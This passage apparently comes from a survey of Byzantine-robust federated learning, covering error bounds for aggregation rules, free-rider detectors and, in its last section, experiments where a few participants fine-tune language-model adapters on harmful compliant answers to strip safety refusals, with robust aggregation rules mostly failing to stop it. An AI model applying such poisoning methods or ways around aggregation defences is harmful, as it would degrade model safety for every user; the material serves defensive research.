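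MultiKrum reduces this waste by averaging the several updates with the lowest scores, and practitioners usually prefer it to Krum. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. For one attacker among ten, their formulas put $\kappa$ between 0.8 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum when it averages nine updates. These ranges overlap, so the bounds do not show which rule is better in the worst case.

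Allouah, Gupta and colleagues also show what $\kappa$ means for training. After $T$ rounds with a suitable learning rate, the best model $\hat\theta$ found so far satisfies

$$\lVert\nabla L_H(\hat\theta)\rVert^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{\text{constant}}{T}$$

Here $L_H$ is the average loss of the honest participants, and its gradient is zero when training has finished. $G^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of the honest gradients. More rounds shrink the second term but not the first. In the proof, every participant sends one exact gradient per round, whereas participants in federated averaging send the result of many local steps.

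If all the honest participants draw their data from the same source, more data removes most of the attackers' effect. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives an error for the trimmed mean in which the part due to attackers is proportional to their share of the participants divided by the square root of the number of examples each participant holds, so a hundred times as much data per participant reduces that part to a tenth.

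### The price of heterogeneity

More data does not help when honest participants have different kinds of data. Suppose that of ten honest participants, seven send 0 and three send 10. The mean is 3, but the median is 0, the same as if the three had not taken part. Krum and a trimmed mean that drops three values from each end also give 0.

No other rule could avoid this entirely. If the server allows for three attackers, the three 10s may be malicious, which makes the honest mean 0. Or the 10s may be honest and three of the 0s malicious, which makes the honest mean 30/7, or about 4.3. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so it must give the same answer. If it answers 0, it may be off by 4.3. If it answers with the midpoint, it is off by about 2.1 in either case.

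Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turn this kind of ambiguity into a lower bound for training. For any training algorithm there are honest participants and attackers such that the final model $\hat{x}$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\hat{x})] - L^\star \ge \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\zeta^2}{\mu}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla L(\hat{x})\rVert^2 \ge \Omega\!\left(\delta\zeta^2\right)$$

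Here $L$ is the honest participants' average loss, $L^\star$ is its lowest possible value, and $\delta$ is the malicious share. $\zeta^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared distance between honest gradients and their mean, $\mu$ is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss, and $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times". However long training lasts, the attackers can always leave an error proportional to their share times the honest participants' heterogeneity, $\zeta^2$. Halving the typical distance between honest gradients therefore quarters the bound.

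Karimireddy, He and Jaggi also measured the problem on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using a small network and data that differed between participants. In one test, all 20 participants were honest, but some digits were much rarer than others. In another, five of 25 participants copied an honest participant's updates, which gave that participant's data extra weight. The server might detect the duplicates, but it cannot identify the original, and a copier can add a little noise to disguise the copy.

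| Rule | Accuracy with no attackers (%) | With pairing (%) | Accuracy with five copiers (%) | With pairing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.75 | 98.74 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Median | 80.36 | 95.59 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.75 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

The median and Krum did worse than the plain mean in both tests, while centred clipping did about as well as the mean. Centred clipping limits each update's distance from an estimate of the correct update, rather than its distance from zero, and is proven robust when up to 10% of participants are malicious. The server has to choose the limit, but the right value depends on the heterogeneity, which the server does not know.

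The columns marked "with pairing" show a remedy that Karimireddy, He and Jaggi call bucketing. The server shuffles the participants into pairs, averages each pair and applies the rule to the averages. With seven 0s and three 10s, the 10s land in separate pairs two times out of three, which makes the median 5, and otherwise the median is 0. Over many rounds the result averages 3.3, close to the true mean of 3. But one attacker spoils a whole pair, so the median with pairing tolerates a malicious share of just under a quarter instead of a half.

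Allouah, Gupta and colleagues mix the updates without randomness, replacing each one with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself, before applying an ordinary rule. They prove that this makes the median and Krum as good as any rule can be, up to a constant factor. For the same ten numbers, the median is then 2.2 if the server allows for one attacker, but still 0 if it allows for three. Protecting against more attackers increases the risk of ignoring honest minorities.

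Heterogeneity also lowers the malicious share that any rule can survive. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, object that the earlier proofs assume a fixed limit on how much honest gradients differ, which fails even for simple regression. They let the limit grow with the honest gradient:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla L_i - \nabla L_H\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\lVert\nabla L_H\rVert^2$$

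$H$ is the set of honest participants. $G$ measures the disagreement that remains at the best common model, and $B$ measures how quickly disagreement grows away from it. Under this assumption no algorithm can give a guarantee once the malicious share reaches $1/(2+B^2)$. That is a half if $B$ is 0, a third if it is 1, and a sixth if it is 2. Below that point, the unavoidable error is at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

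For ten participants and $B=1$, going from one attacker to three multiplies this by 21. A server cannot easily determine $B$ for its own federation, because it would have to measure $B$ on the honest participants and does not know who they are.

Training can avoid these bounds if the model is large enough to fit everyone's data perfectly, because all honest gradients are then zero at the best model and $G$ is 0. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi prove that training can then reach the exact optimum despite attackers if $B$ and the malicious share are small enough. As training goes on, the honest updates become more alike, so a hostile one stands out.

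### Large models and unvetted users

A language model's large size doesn't guarantee this escape route, because people continue the same text in different ways. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "vaccines are". If two honest participants would complete this differently and nothing else in the text distinguishes them, no model of any size can fit both perfectly.

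El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue more broadly that a large model cannot be both highly accurate and secure against poisoning. Training consists of estimating the mean of many users' gradients over and over, so they reason that secure training is at least as hard as estimating a mean securely. Their theorem concerns $N$ users who each submit a list of $d$ numbers, whose length as a vector is at most $\Delta$. An unknown $f$ of the users are poisoners who may submit anything within that limit. Then no method can guarantee a squared error smaller than

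$$\frac{f^2}{(N-f)^2}\,\Delta^2$$

The proof is the argument about seven 0s and three 10s. Shifting those numbers to -5 and 5 makes $\Delta$ equal to 5, and the formula gives an error of 3/7 × 5, or about 2.1, as before.

The number of parameters, $d$, enters the formula through $\Delta$, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect to grow like $\sqrt{d}$, as the length of a vector does when every entry has a typical size of about 1. For a model with $10^{12}$ parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, the squared error is then about $10^6$. They consider one in a thousand very optimistic, since Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone.

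That figure overstates the problem, because an error of length 1,000 is only a thousandth of $\Delta$, which is a million. Spread evenly over the parameters, the error is 0.001 each. The attackers could do more harm by concentrating it on a few parameters, but the theorem allows this only because it also allows honest users to differ just as much on those parameters. Relative to $\Delta$, the bound depends on the malicious share and not on the size of the model.

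Model size does weaken the rules that servers use. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) assumes that honest updates have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in any direction. With a malicious share $\varepsilon$ and $d$ weights, the best methods have an error of about $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, while the error of the median and the trimmed mean can reach about $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$. These two rules treat each weight separately, so an attacker can shift every weight slightly without standing out on any of them, and the shifts add up. The original proof for Krum is also harder to apply to large models. With one attacker among ten participants, it requires the true gradient to be nearly five times as long as the typical error in an honest participant's estimate, and that error grows like $\sqrt{d}$.

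One objection to El-Mhamdi and colleagues is that many federations don't train a huge model on text from strangers. For example, a few hospitals that know each other might fine-tune small adapters. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) describes such a set-up, in which the base model stays frozen and malicious participants can alter only the small trained modules. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter cuts the factor $\sqrt{d}$ from 4,096 to 362. Vetting the participants also makes attackers less likely, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues call for better ways to certify who supplies data.

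The reply only partly succeeds. Hospitals still have different patients, so the error due to heterogeneity remains. Each member also has more influence in a small federation: one attacker among ten makes $f/(N-f)$ equal to 1/9, over a hundred times the value for one in a thousand. The frozen base model, too, has usually been trained on unvetted text. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that fine-tuning on reliable data improves a model's usual behaviour but guarantees little about its response to unexpected prompts.

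Making sure that every participant runs the approved training code would not be enough either. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Kairouz and colleagues conjectured that altered data can do less harm than a handwritten update. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point to a proof that, for linear and logistic regression with personalised models, a poisoned dataset can do about as much harm as any handwritten update. The proof relies on convexity, which neural networks lack, so the conjecture may still hold for language models.

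### Adapters with shared structure

The bounds above allow honest participants to differ in any direction. A server with information about how honest updates are likely to differ can improve on these bounds. *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (He, Chen and Feng, 2026) applies this idea to adapters. In an adapter $BA$, the matrix $A$ picks out a few features of the input and $B$ determines what the model does with them. The paper assumes that honest participants use almost the same features but may use them very differently, so the $A$s agree, up to a change of coordinates, while the $B$s vary. It calls a participant contaminated if its adapter relies on other features, whether because the participant is malicious or because it is working on an unrelated task.

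Suppose a weight matrix has one row and two columns, and the shared feature is the first column. Three honest hospitals change the matrix by (1.0, 0), (0.2, 0) and (-0.1, 0), and a contaminated participant changes it by (0.3, 0.8). A median of the first column would treat the first hospital as an outlier. In the method of He and colleagues, the server instead subtracts the participants' weight matrices from one another in pairs, which cancels the base model. In the second column, the difference between any two hospitals is zero, while every difference that involves the contaminated participant is 0.8 or -0.8. In practice the server has to estimate the shared features from noisy differences. It keeps a participant if the part of the difference outside those features is small in at least about half of that participant's pairs.

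Each remaining participant then gets its own improved model. It keeps its own values for the shared features, and the server averages everything else across the honest group, which removes noise. If the noise is spread evenly over all directions and the server knows the shared features exactly, the share of squared error that remains is

$$1-\frac{(|C|-1)(p-r)}{|C|\,p}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of honest participants, $p$ the number of columns and $r$ the rank. With nine honest participants, 4,096 columns and rank 16, only 11% of the error would remain. Since the method compares whole weight matrices, it also avoids the mismatch that comes from averaging $A$ and $B$ separately.

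He and colleagues say they require an honest majority, but their proof that the server can find the shared features requires a much larger honest share. At rank 3, even with the most favourable constants, the proof allows fewer than one in 48 pairs of participants to include a contaminated one. With ten participants, a single contaminated one appears in nine of the 45 pairs, or one in five, which is well over that limit.

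The method worked well beyond those limits in their experiments. In simulated regressions with 40% of participants contaminated, it had a lower average error than local training in every setting, although it missed 20 to 25% of the contaminated participants in the largest setting. They also trained a tiny Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to continue a sequence by copying an earlier part of it. Nine of the ten participants were honest, and the method correctly identified the tenth, which had trained on a mismatched copying task.

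| Average accuracy of the nine honest participants | Same task (%) | Different versions of the task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 78.27 | 77.77 |
| Mean of all ten | 62.94 | 75.96 |
| Mean of the nine honest participants | 79.17 | 76.96 |
| Collaborative Alignment | 78.48 | 77.90 |

The method prevented the damage but improved on training alone by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. The formula for the refined model suggests that participants gain little from an honest participant's work because almost everything it learns is in the shared features, and each participant keeps its own values for those.

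The same property limits cheating. The contaminated participants in both experiments were merely different and did not try to avoid detection. An attacker that used the shared features and reversed the sign of $B$ would pass the test, but its reversed values would not enter anyone else's model. A free-rider that returned the base model unchanged would also pass, because its difference from an honest participant involves only the shared features. But it would get back essentially the base model.

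## Experiments with simulated free-riders and ways of detecting them

Robust aggregation rules do little about free-riders, whose updates are often small or close to the previous round's average. In *FRIDA*, Recasens, Horváth and colleagues (2024) note that Krum and similar rules target open attacks and may not suit passive free-riding. To catch a free-rider, the server has to look for signs that no training took place. Researchers have tried this mostly on small image classifiers with five to 100 participants.

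Most of these experiments report an F1 score. It combines precision $P$, the share of flagged participants that really are free-riders, with recall $R$, the share of free-riders that the server flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1, but a useless one can score well above 0. If one of eight participants is a free-rider and the server flags all eight, recall is 1, precision is 1/8 and F1 is 0.22.

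### Unusual statistics

Lin and colleagues ran the first experiment with a simulated free-rider in 2019, with 100 participants that trained a small network on handwritten digits. One participant had no data and sent random numbers as its update. They first tried to detect the fake update with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. An unusual update should be hard to reconstruct, but the autoencoder reconstructed the fake one better than any honest one. Lin and colleagues suspect that the fake numbers varied so little that the autoencoder could easily memorise them.

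DAGMM, a more elaborate detector, did catch the free-rider. It combines the compressed version of each update with two measures of the reconstruction error, and estimates how common that combination is among the participants. The fake update got the highest anomaly score both early in training and near the end. It still did when its values had the same spread as those in honest updates, and when most honest participants held images of only one digit.

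DAGMM was less reliable at detecting a free-rider that resubmits the last change in the common model. It missed this free-rider when the server took small steps, because the resubmitted change was then much smaller than an honest update. Lin and colleagues therefore gave the detector the standard deviation of each update as an additional input and named the result STD-DAGMM. They assumed that free-riders are idle in every round and do not collude.

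STD-DAGMM has done worse in later tests by other researchers. Recasens and colleagues tried it on a small image classifier with 100 participants, using free-riders that resubmit the last change with added noise. Its F1 score was 0.29 with ten free-riders and 0.05 with 40. In *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, Nakamura (2026) tested it with one free-rider among ten participants, and its scores ranged from below 0.1 to 0.98 depending on the data and the kind of fake update. Nakamura suggests it may have struggled because it has to learn beforehand what honest updates look like, and the participants' data changed between that stage and the detection stage, as data in a real federation also does over time.

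### Which weights move

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack*, try to detect free-riders from how weights change during local training. Each participant counts how many local passes change each weight in the next-to-last layer by more than the layer's average. Suppose four weights change by 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The average change is 0.3, so only the fourth weight's count goes up. After three similar passes, the counts are 0, 0, 0 and 3. Chen and colleagues call these counts the weight-evolving frequency. The counts are similar across honest participants, but a free-rider has no data from which to work out which weights should change most.

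Participants send these counts along with their updates. The server compares them, divides the participants into two groups and maintains a separate model for each group, so that free-riders get a model built only from each other's fake updates. The server doesn't need to know which group is honest. If nine of ten participants are free-riders, the honest one will look like the outlier, but it still gets its own model and the free-riders get nothing from it.

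The experiments used ten participants, of which one to nine were free-riders, and five datasets, three of images, two of personal records and none of text. Chen and colleagues measured the accuracy of the best model that the free-riders obtained, but did not report how often the server misjudged a participant. On CIFAR-10, three free-riders that resubmitted the last change obtained a model with 84.9% accuracy under plain averaging and 19.7% under the defence, where guessing would score 10%. The defence was weaker on records from a bank's marketing campaign, where it cut the free-riders' accuracy from 82.9% to 70.0% and guessing would score 50%.

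The results without a defence fit the theory that idle participants mainly delay training. With nine free-riders and one honest participant, the digit classifier still reached 95.7% accuracy. On the harder CIFAR-10 task, the shared model reached 66.0%, compared with 82.6% when five participants were honest.

Because the server adds up the counts over all rounds, a participant that trained at first keeps its credit after it stops. Nakamura simulated three participants in ten that trained for two rounds and then stopped. On handwritten digits, the method's average F1 score was at most 0.41 for every kind of fake update. Using only the current round's counts often helped, but F1 scores for resubmitted changes still ranged from 0.10 to 0.70.

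Nakamura's own method, S2-WEF, relies on the server already having every past common model, which lets it calculate the counts that a resubmitted change would produce. In each round, the server scores every participant on how closely their counts match this simulated pattern and how far those counts are from the other participants' counts. Both a close match and a large distance are suspicious. The server sorts the participants into two groups by these scores. It flags the more unusual group only if the groups are clearly separate and at least half of that group's members exceed a threshold on one of the scores.

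Both scores are necessary. On a set of income records, the score that compares participants with each other caught every free-rider that returned the common model with added noise, but none that closely imitated the model's last change. The score based on the simulated pattern caught over 99% of the imitators, but none of the free-riders that added noise.

The main test had ten participants, one of which began free-riding in the third round. It covered four datasets (three of images and the income records, again no text), two ways of dividing the data and five kinds of fake update. The average F1 score was at least 0.90 in 39 of the 40 combinations and 0.86 in the other. In further tests, the score stayed above 0.95 with up to four free-riders in ten, and with federations of five to 50 participants. The method assumes that free-riders are a minority.

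S2-WEF raises far more false alarms when every participant is honest. In runs without free-riders, it wrongly flagged 8.8% of participants per round on the income records and 9.7% on CIFAR-10. For ten participants over 80 rounds, the CIFAR-10 rate means about 78 false alarms, while the reported precision of 0.964 with one free-rider implies only about three. This is probably because the method looks for the most unusual group, which in the absence of a free-rider consists of honest participants with slightly odd updates. A federation of institutions that know each other may well have no free-riders most of the time, so the false-alarm rate without free-riders could be the more relevant one.

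False alarms do little harm in Nakamura's set-up, because the server only leaves the flagged update out of that round. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.1% with the detector and 90.3% without it. False alarms would matter more if a flagged participant lost its payment or its membership. Real free-riders face the same mild penalty, and still receive the common model after the server flags them.

Another weakness of both methods is that the participants calculate the counts themselves. The server receives only the finished update and cannot check how the weights changed during training. Nakamura acknowledges that a free-rider could learn to produce realistic counts, and suggests that the server pick the layer at random.

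### Traces of training data

FRIDA adapts two kinds of privacy attack to look for direct evidence that a participant trained on data. Membership inference tests whether a particular example was in the training data, and property inference estimates a feature of the whole dataset, such as how common each label is.

For the membership tests, the server sends every participant 100 labelled examples, called canaries, in each round, and participants must train on them after training on their own data. The loss test checks whether a participant's returned model makes much larger errors on the canaries than the other participants' models do. The cosine test compares the direction of the participant's update with the directions that training on the canaries would produce, and with the directions that similar examples kept back by the server would produce. If the update is no closer to the canaries'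 directions than to those of the other examples, the server flags the participant.

The property tests need no canaries. The server uses the last layer of a participant's update to estimate how common each label is in that participant's data. An honest participant's label mix should vary from round to round about as much as other participants' mixes do, so the consistency test flags participants whose mixes vary much more or much less. The diversity test checks whether the estimated mix is just a blend of the federation's average and an even spread over all labels, as made-up updates tend to produce.

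Recasens and colleagues tested all four on AlexNet, an image classifier with 62 million parameters. The table gives F1 scores for one free-rider among eight participants on CIFAR-10. This free-rider imitated the size and spread of honest updates, which made it the hardest to detect of the three kinds they tried.

| Test | Similar data | Moderately uneven data | Very uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
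| Loss on canaries | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Cosine with canaries | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Consistency of label mix | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Diversity of label mix | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Length of the update | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

When participants held very different data, the consistency test did no better than flagging everyone. The length of the update, the simplest measure, beat all four FRIDA tests on moderately uneven data. The evidence for FRIDA is stronger on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. There the diversity test scored at least 0.98 for every division of the data, while the length of the update scored only 0.60 when participants held similar data.

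With 100 participants, similar data and a smaller network, the cosine test scored between 0.90 and 0.97, whether there were 10, 20 or 40 free-riders. It checks each participant separately, so a large number of free-riders doesn't distort it. The loss test, which compares participants with the group, scored between 0.26 and 0.66.

The canary tests show that a participant trained on the server's examples, but they do not show that it has useful data of its own. Recasens and colleagues assume a free-rider that cannot train at all. When they instead simulated one that trained only on the canaries, the cosine test could not distinguish it from honest participants, although the loss test still could.

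### The cost in privacy

A hospital might join a federation because it doesn't want anyone to run membership or property inference on its records. Membership inference could reveal that a certain patient was treated there, and property inference could reveal what share of its patients have each diagnosis. FRIDA runs the membership tests only on the server's own canaries, so an honest participant reveals little by passing them. But the tests require access to individual updates, and a server with that access could run the same attack on real patients' records. The property tests reveal more because they work by estimating the hospital's mix of diagnoses.

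Participants can protect their private data with differential privacy, which limits each example's effect on the update and adds noise, so that the update reveals little about any single record. Recasens and colleagues applied it at three strengths, with one free-rider among eight participants. The noise also hid the evidence of honest work, and the cosine test's F1 score fell to between 0.20 and 0.25, about what the server would get by flagging everyone.

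The property tests held up better. The consistency test still scored between 0.57 and 0.98, depending mostly on the kind of free-rider. The diversity test scored at least 0.88 against two kinds of free-rider but at most 0.39 against one that resubmits the last change with noise, so Recasens and colleagues are too generous in including it among the tests they call robust. Where the property tests work, the server can still learn about the participants' label mixes, because this kind of differential privacy protects individual records and does not guarantee that the overall mix stays hidden.

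Secure aggregation is a bigger obstacle, because it hides the individual updates that all these detectors need. Recasens and colleagues suggest using two servers, one that knows who sent each update and another that sees the updates without names. Participants would have to trust the servers not to combine their information. Detection on encrypted data is also possible in some settings, such as vertical federated learning, in which the participants hold different information about the same people (*PVF-FD*, 2025). In *Detect & Score*, Xhemrishi, Graell Amat and Pejó (2025) also aim to detect misbehaviour and score contributions while preserving privacy.

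### Scoring contributions

Monitoring only the accuracy of the common model may not reveal free-riders. In *Deceptive Synthetic Updates*, Lee, Gong and Kang (2025) simulated 100 participants training a model to recognise sleep stages from brain recordings. With 30 free-riders, accuracy under plain averaging stayed within 1% of its original value of 77.4%. With 70, it fell to between 70% and 74%, a relative drop of 4.1% to 9.5%, and training took up to 39 rounds to settle instead of 17. In a comparison of six training methods, the drops with 70 free-riders were larger, from 6.1% to 17.1%. When all 100 participants were free-riders, accuracy under plain averaging fell from 80.7% to 36% or less.

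These free-riders trained on artificial recordings derived from their own real ones, with the correct labels, so they contributed some information. That probably explains part of the good performance. Lee and colleagues call their free-riders stealthy, but they did not test any detector, so the experiment shows only that the common model still performs well with such participants.

The server could estimate how much each participant adds instead of looking for idleness. The standard measure is the Shapley value, a participant's average contribution over all the orders in which the participants could have joined. Suppose a base model scores 60%, and two clinics have such similar data that either one alone raises the score to 80%, while both together raise it to 82%. Each clinic adds 20 points if it joins before the other and 2 if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 11. An idle third clinic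 adds nothing in any order and gets 0, provided that training runs long enough to make up for the delay the idle clinic causes.

A value near zero is hard to interpret. A small honest clinic might add half a point of accuracy, which is less than the 1.2-point standard error of an 82% score on a 1,000-question test. An honest clinic with poor labels might add nothing or even lower the score. Exact values also take a lot of computation, because ten participants can form 1,024 groups and the server would have to evaluate a model from each. Recasens and colleagues note that faster approximations tend to be better at ranking participants than at identifying those that contribute nothing.

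*Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* avoids test data and looks at how evenly an update's changes to the last layer are spread over the classes. If $p_c$ is the share of the change that belongs to class $c$, the score is approximately

$$S = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

An update spread evenly over ten classes scores 2.30, and one spread evenly over two classes scores 0.69. In each of five simulations on CIFAR-10, one of the five participants was a free-rider that trained on a few duplicated images. The server flagged participants whose scores were outliers. It identified the free-rider reliably from about the middle of the 200 rounds, but often missed it early on and sometimes flagged honest participants instead. The paper says that a participant that does no training at all is easy to catch by checking the length of its update. That check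 catches a participant that returns the model unchanged, but the experiment did not include free-riders that submit made-up numbers to hide that they did not train.

An honest clinic that sees only two of the ten diseases can also get a low score. The paper compared the scores with the accuracy each participant could reach by training alone. On data that was already divided between participants, the correlation was 0.82 for images of skin lesions but only 0.35 for handwriting.

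*WinFLoRA* weights language-model adapters by how noisy they are, which does not distinguish idle participants from honest ones. An honest participant with strict privacy rules gets a low weight because it adds more noise, while an idle one that returns its adapter unchanged adds none.

Participants that do only part of the work are even harder to judge. A hospital that promises to train on 600 records but uses only 300 still sends an update based on real training, so the update should pass a test for idleness. The hospital's contribution score might be lower, but so would the score of an honest hospital that had only 300 records.

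### Large language models

Only one detection experiment in this section used text, and it did not test free-riders. *Layer-Wise Weight Statistics for Node Classification and Defense* (Berns, Akai and colleagues, 2025) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. In half of the 20 training runs, one of the ten participants had the wrong label on 10% of its reviews. The detector used eight simple statistics for each of the model's six layers, such as the mean, the standard deviation and the number of outlying weights. Five standard classifiers learned to tell normal runs from abnormal ones using these statistics, with accuracies between 93% and 98%. The method targets mislabelled data, whether malicious or accidental, and it classifies whole runs, so it doesn't directly identify the participant responsible.

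Those accuracies may also be too high. The scores of a simpler baseline are all multiples of 1/39, which suggests a test set of 39 items out of about 200. A total of 200 would match ten items from each of the 20 runs. Berns and colleagues don't say whether they kept items from the same run together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the classifiers could have learned to recognise individual runs instead of signs of wrong labels.

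*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) applies a simple classifier to the adapters, but trains it on benign and malicious examples, not on examples from idle participants. The closest experiment to a free-rider test on large models is the reward experiment by Witt and colleagues, in which adapters filled with zeros or random numbers received rewards of about zero. Nakamura lists federated language models as future work for S2-WEF.

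Several features of language-model training would interfere with the image-based detectors. S2-WEF uses the next-to-last layer, while the entropy score and FRIDA's property tests use the last. Participants that train adapters often leave these layers frozen, so an honest participant's weights there don't change either. The server could examine the layers that have adapters instead, but it would have to compare the products $BA$ rather than the separate factors. The label-based tests also assume a fixed list of classes, whereas a model that writes text chooses among tens of thousands of word fragments. The diversity test worked better with 100 classes than with ten, but a whole vocabulary is far larger.

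Free-riders are also harder to detect when training is short. The entropy score became reliable only after dozens of rounds, whereas the FlowerTune benchmark fine-tunes language models in 15 rounds. FRIDA's loss test also works better later in training, because early on the shared model is improving for everyone, so free-riders' errors on the canaries fall too. S2-WEF should work better in short training, since it evaluates each round separately and caught free-riders that stopped training in the third round.

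The size of the update is a problem mainly for STD-DAGMM. In the version that Recasens and colleagues built, the first layer of the autoencoder has 128 units, each connected to every number in the update. For AlexNet, that would mean about 8 billion connections, and they ran this detector only on a much smaller network. Adapters shrink the update, but the detector would still need a lot of computation. A language model with rank-16 adapters on 128 matrices of size 4,096 × 4,096 sends 16.8 million numbers per update, so the first layer would need over 2 billion connections.

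## Experiments in which participants make the common model worse, unsafe or biased

Researchers have tested poisoning on language models far more directly than they have tested free-riding. Most of their experiments simulate three to ten participants who fine-tune an open model with adapters.

### Participants that train on harmful answers

A chatbot learns to refuse dangerous requests by training on examples of such refusals. *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show that a few participants can undo this training for everyone. The malicious participants follow the training procedure exactly but use examples in which the answer complies with a harmful request. These examples are easy to get, because public datasets for safety research contain them and another language model can write more.

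Ye and colleagues simulated a federation of ten participants with 500 examples each. Seven held ordinary chat conversations and three held harmful examples. The participants tuned Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for 100 rounds, and the server picked three of them in each round. The researchers then sent the common model harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and used a second language model to classify each answer as safe or unsafe.

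When all participants were honest and trained on conversations from the LMSYS-Chat dataset, 66% of the common model's answers were safe. With three malicious participants, the share fell to 26% if their examples came from a public dataset and to 11% if a language model had written them. When the honest participants used the WildChat dataset instead, 43% of answers were safe without an attack, and the same two attacks lowered the share to 12% and 6%. The model's helpfulness on ordinary questions fell by at most 0.35 on a ten-point scale, so a server that monitored only helpfulness would have detected little change.

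*Safe-FedLLM*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, repeats the experiment with two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and varies the number of malicious participants. The table shows the mean share of safe answers under plain averaging across four pairings of honest and harmful datasets.

| Malicious participants out of ten | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
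| 0 | 65 | 96 |
| 2 | 13 | 50 |
| 3 | 10 | 35 |
| 4 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 6 | 17 |

On Llama, two malicious participants were enough to cause most of the damage, and adding more made little difference. Qwen was more resistant, but two malicious participants still made it lose nearly half of its safe answers. With two, helpfulness again changed by less than half a point.

### How standard robust rules fared on adapters

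Ye and colleagues also tested whether robust aggregation would stop the attack. They tried the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and three other rules. DnC, one of these, finds the direction in which the updates differ most and drops the updates that are most extreme in that direction. Another, FoolsGold, gives less weight to participants whose updates keep pointing the same way. No rule brought the share of safe answers above 28%. The paper gives the best improvement as four percentage points, but its results include gains of up to 5.4 points when scored by the language-model judge and 15 points on a cruder measure based on matching fixed strings. The model remained unsafe in every case.

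They attribute the failure to the similarity between honest and malicious training. Both push the model towards doing what the user asks by teaching it to answer requests in detail, though the requests in the malicious data are harmful. In another run, ten participants held five kinds of data, two of which were harmful. The updates from harmful data did not form a recognisable cluster, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest participants.

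*Safe-FedLLM* compares a longer list of rules in a setting where three in ten participants are malicious. FLAME is a defence against backdoors, and LASA sparsifies the updates layer by layer before combining them. The scores are again means over the four pairings of datasets.

| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B: safe answers (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B: safe answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, no attackers | 65 | 96 |
| Mean | 10 | 35 |
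| Trimmed mean | 8 | 42 |
| Residual reweighting | 9 | 35 |
| LASA | 10 | 44 |
| FoolsGold | 11 | 46 |
| MultiKrum | 11 | 59 |
| FLAME | 11 | 64 |
| DnC | 11 | 64 |

The paper concludes that traditional defences fail on adapters. This conclusion is right for Llama, where no rule helped, but too strong for Qwen, where DnC and FLAME recovered almost half of the lost safety. It is unclear why the two models differ so much.

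The rules may also have failed partly because each round had so few participants. If the server picks three participants at random from ten, of which three are malicious, attackers form a majority in 18% of rounds, and no robust rule works against a malicious majority. When just one of the three is malicious, the theoretical lower limit on a rule's error factor $\kappa$ is 1, eight times the limit for one attacker among ten. Krum in its original form cannot score the updates in such a round, because the number of neighbours it counts, $n-f-2$, is zero. The rules would have a better chance in a federation of ten hospitals that all take part in every round, although honest and malicious updates would still be similar.

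Larger federations did no better in the only experiment that tested them. Ye and colleagues used 50 and 100 participants, 30% of them malicious. Models trained with plain averaging, Krum or DnC gave safe answers between 9% and 15% of the time, compared with about 55% without an attack.

### A classifier that reads adapters

The defence in *Safe-FedLLM* gives the server examples of what a malicious update looks like. Before the federation starts, the server simulates participants that train on harmful or ordinary data and records how their adapters change. From each adapter it takes the change in the $B$ matrices of the model's first layer, writes these numbers as one long list and scales the list to length 1. This gives a vector $\tilde x$ that shows the direction of the change but not its size. A simple classifier then turns the vector into a probability that the update is malicious:

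$$s = \sigma(a^\top \tilde x + c)$$

The vector $a$ holds one learned weight for each number in the list, $c$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The server treats an update as malicious if $s$ is at least 0.8.

This result and the finding by Ye and colleagues that malicious updates don't cluster can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Suppose two honest participants send (9, 1) and (-8, 1), while two malicious ones send (9, -1) and (-8, -1). Each honest update is much closer to a malicious one than to the other honest one, so a rule based on distances would group honest updates with malicious ones. A server with labelled examples can learn to ignore the first number and use only the sign of the second, which separates the two groups.

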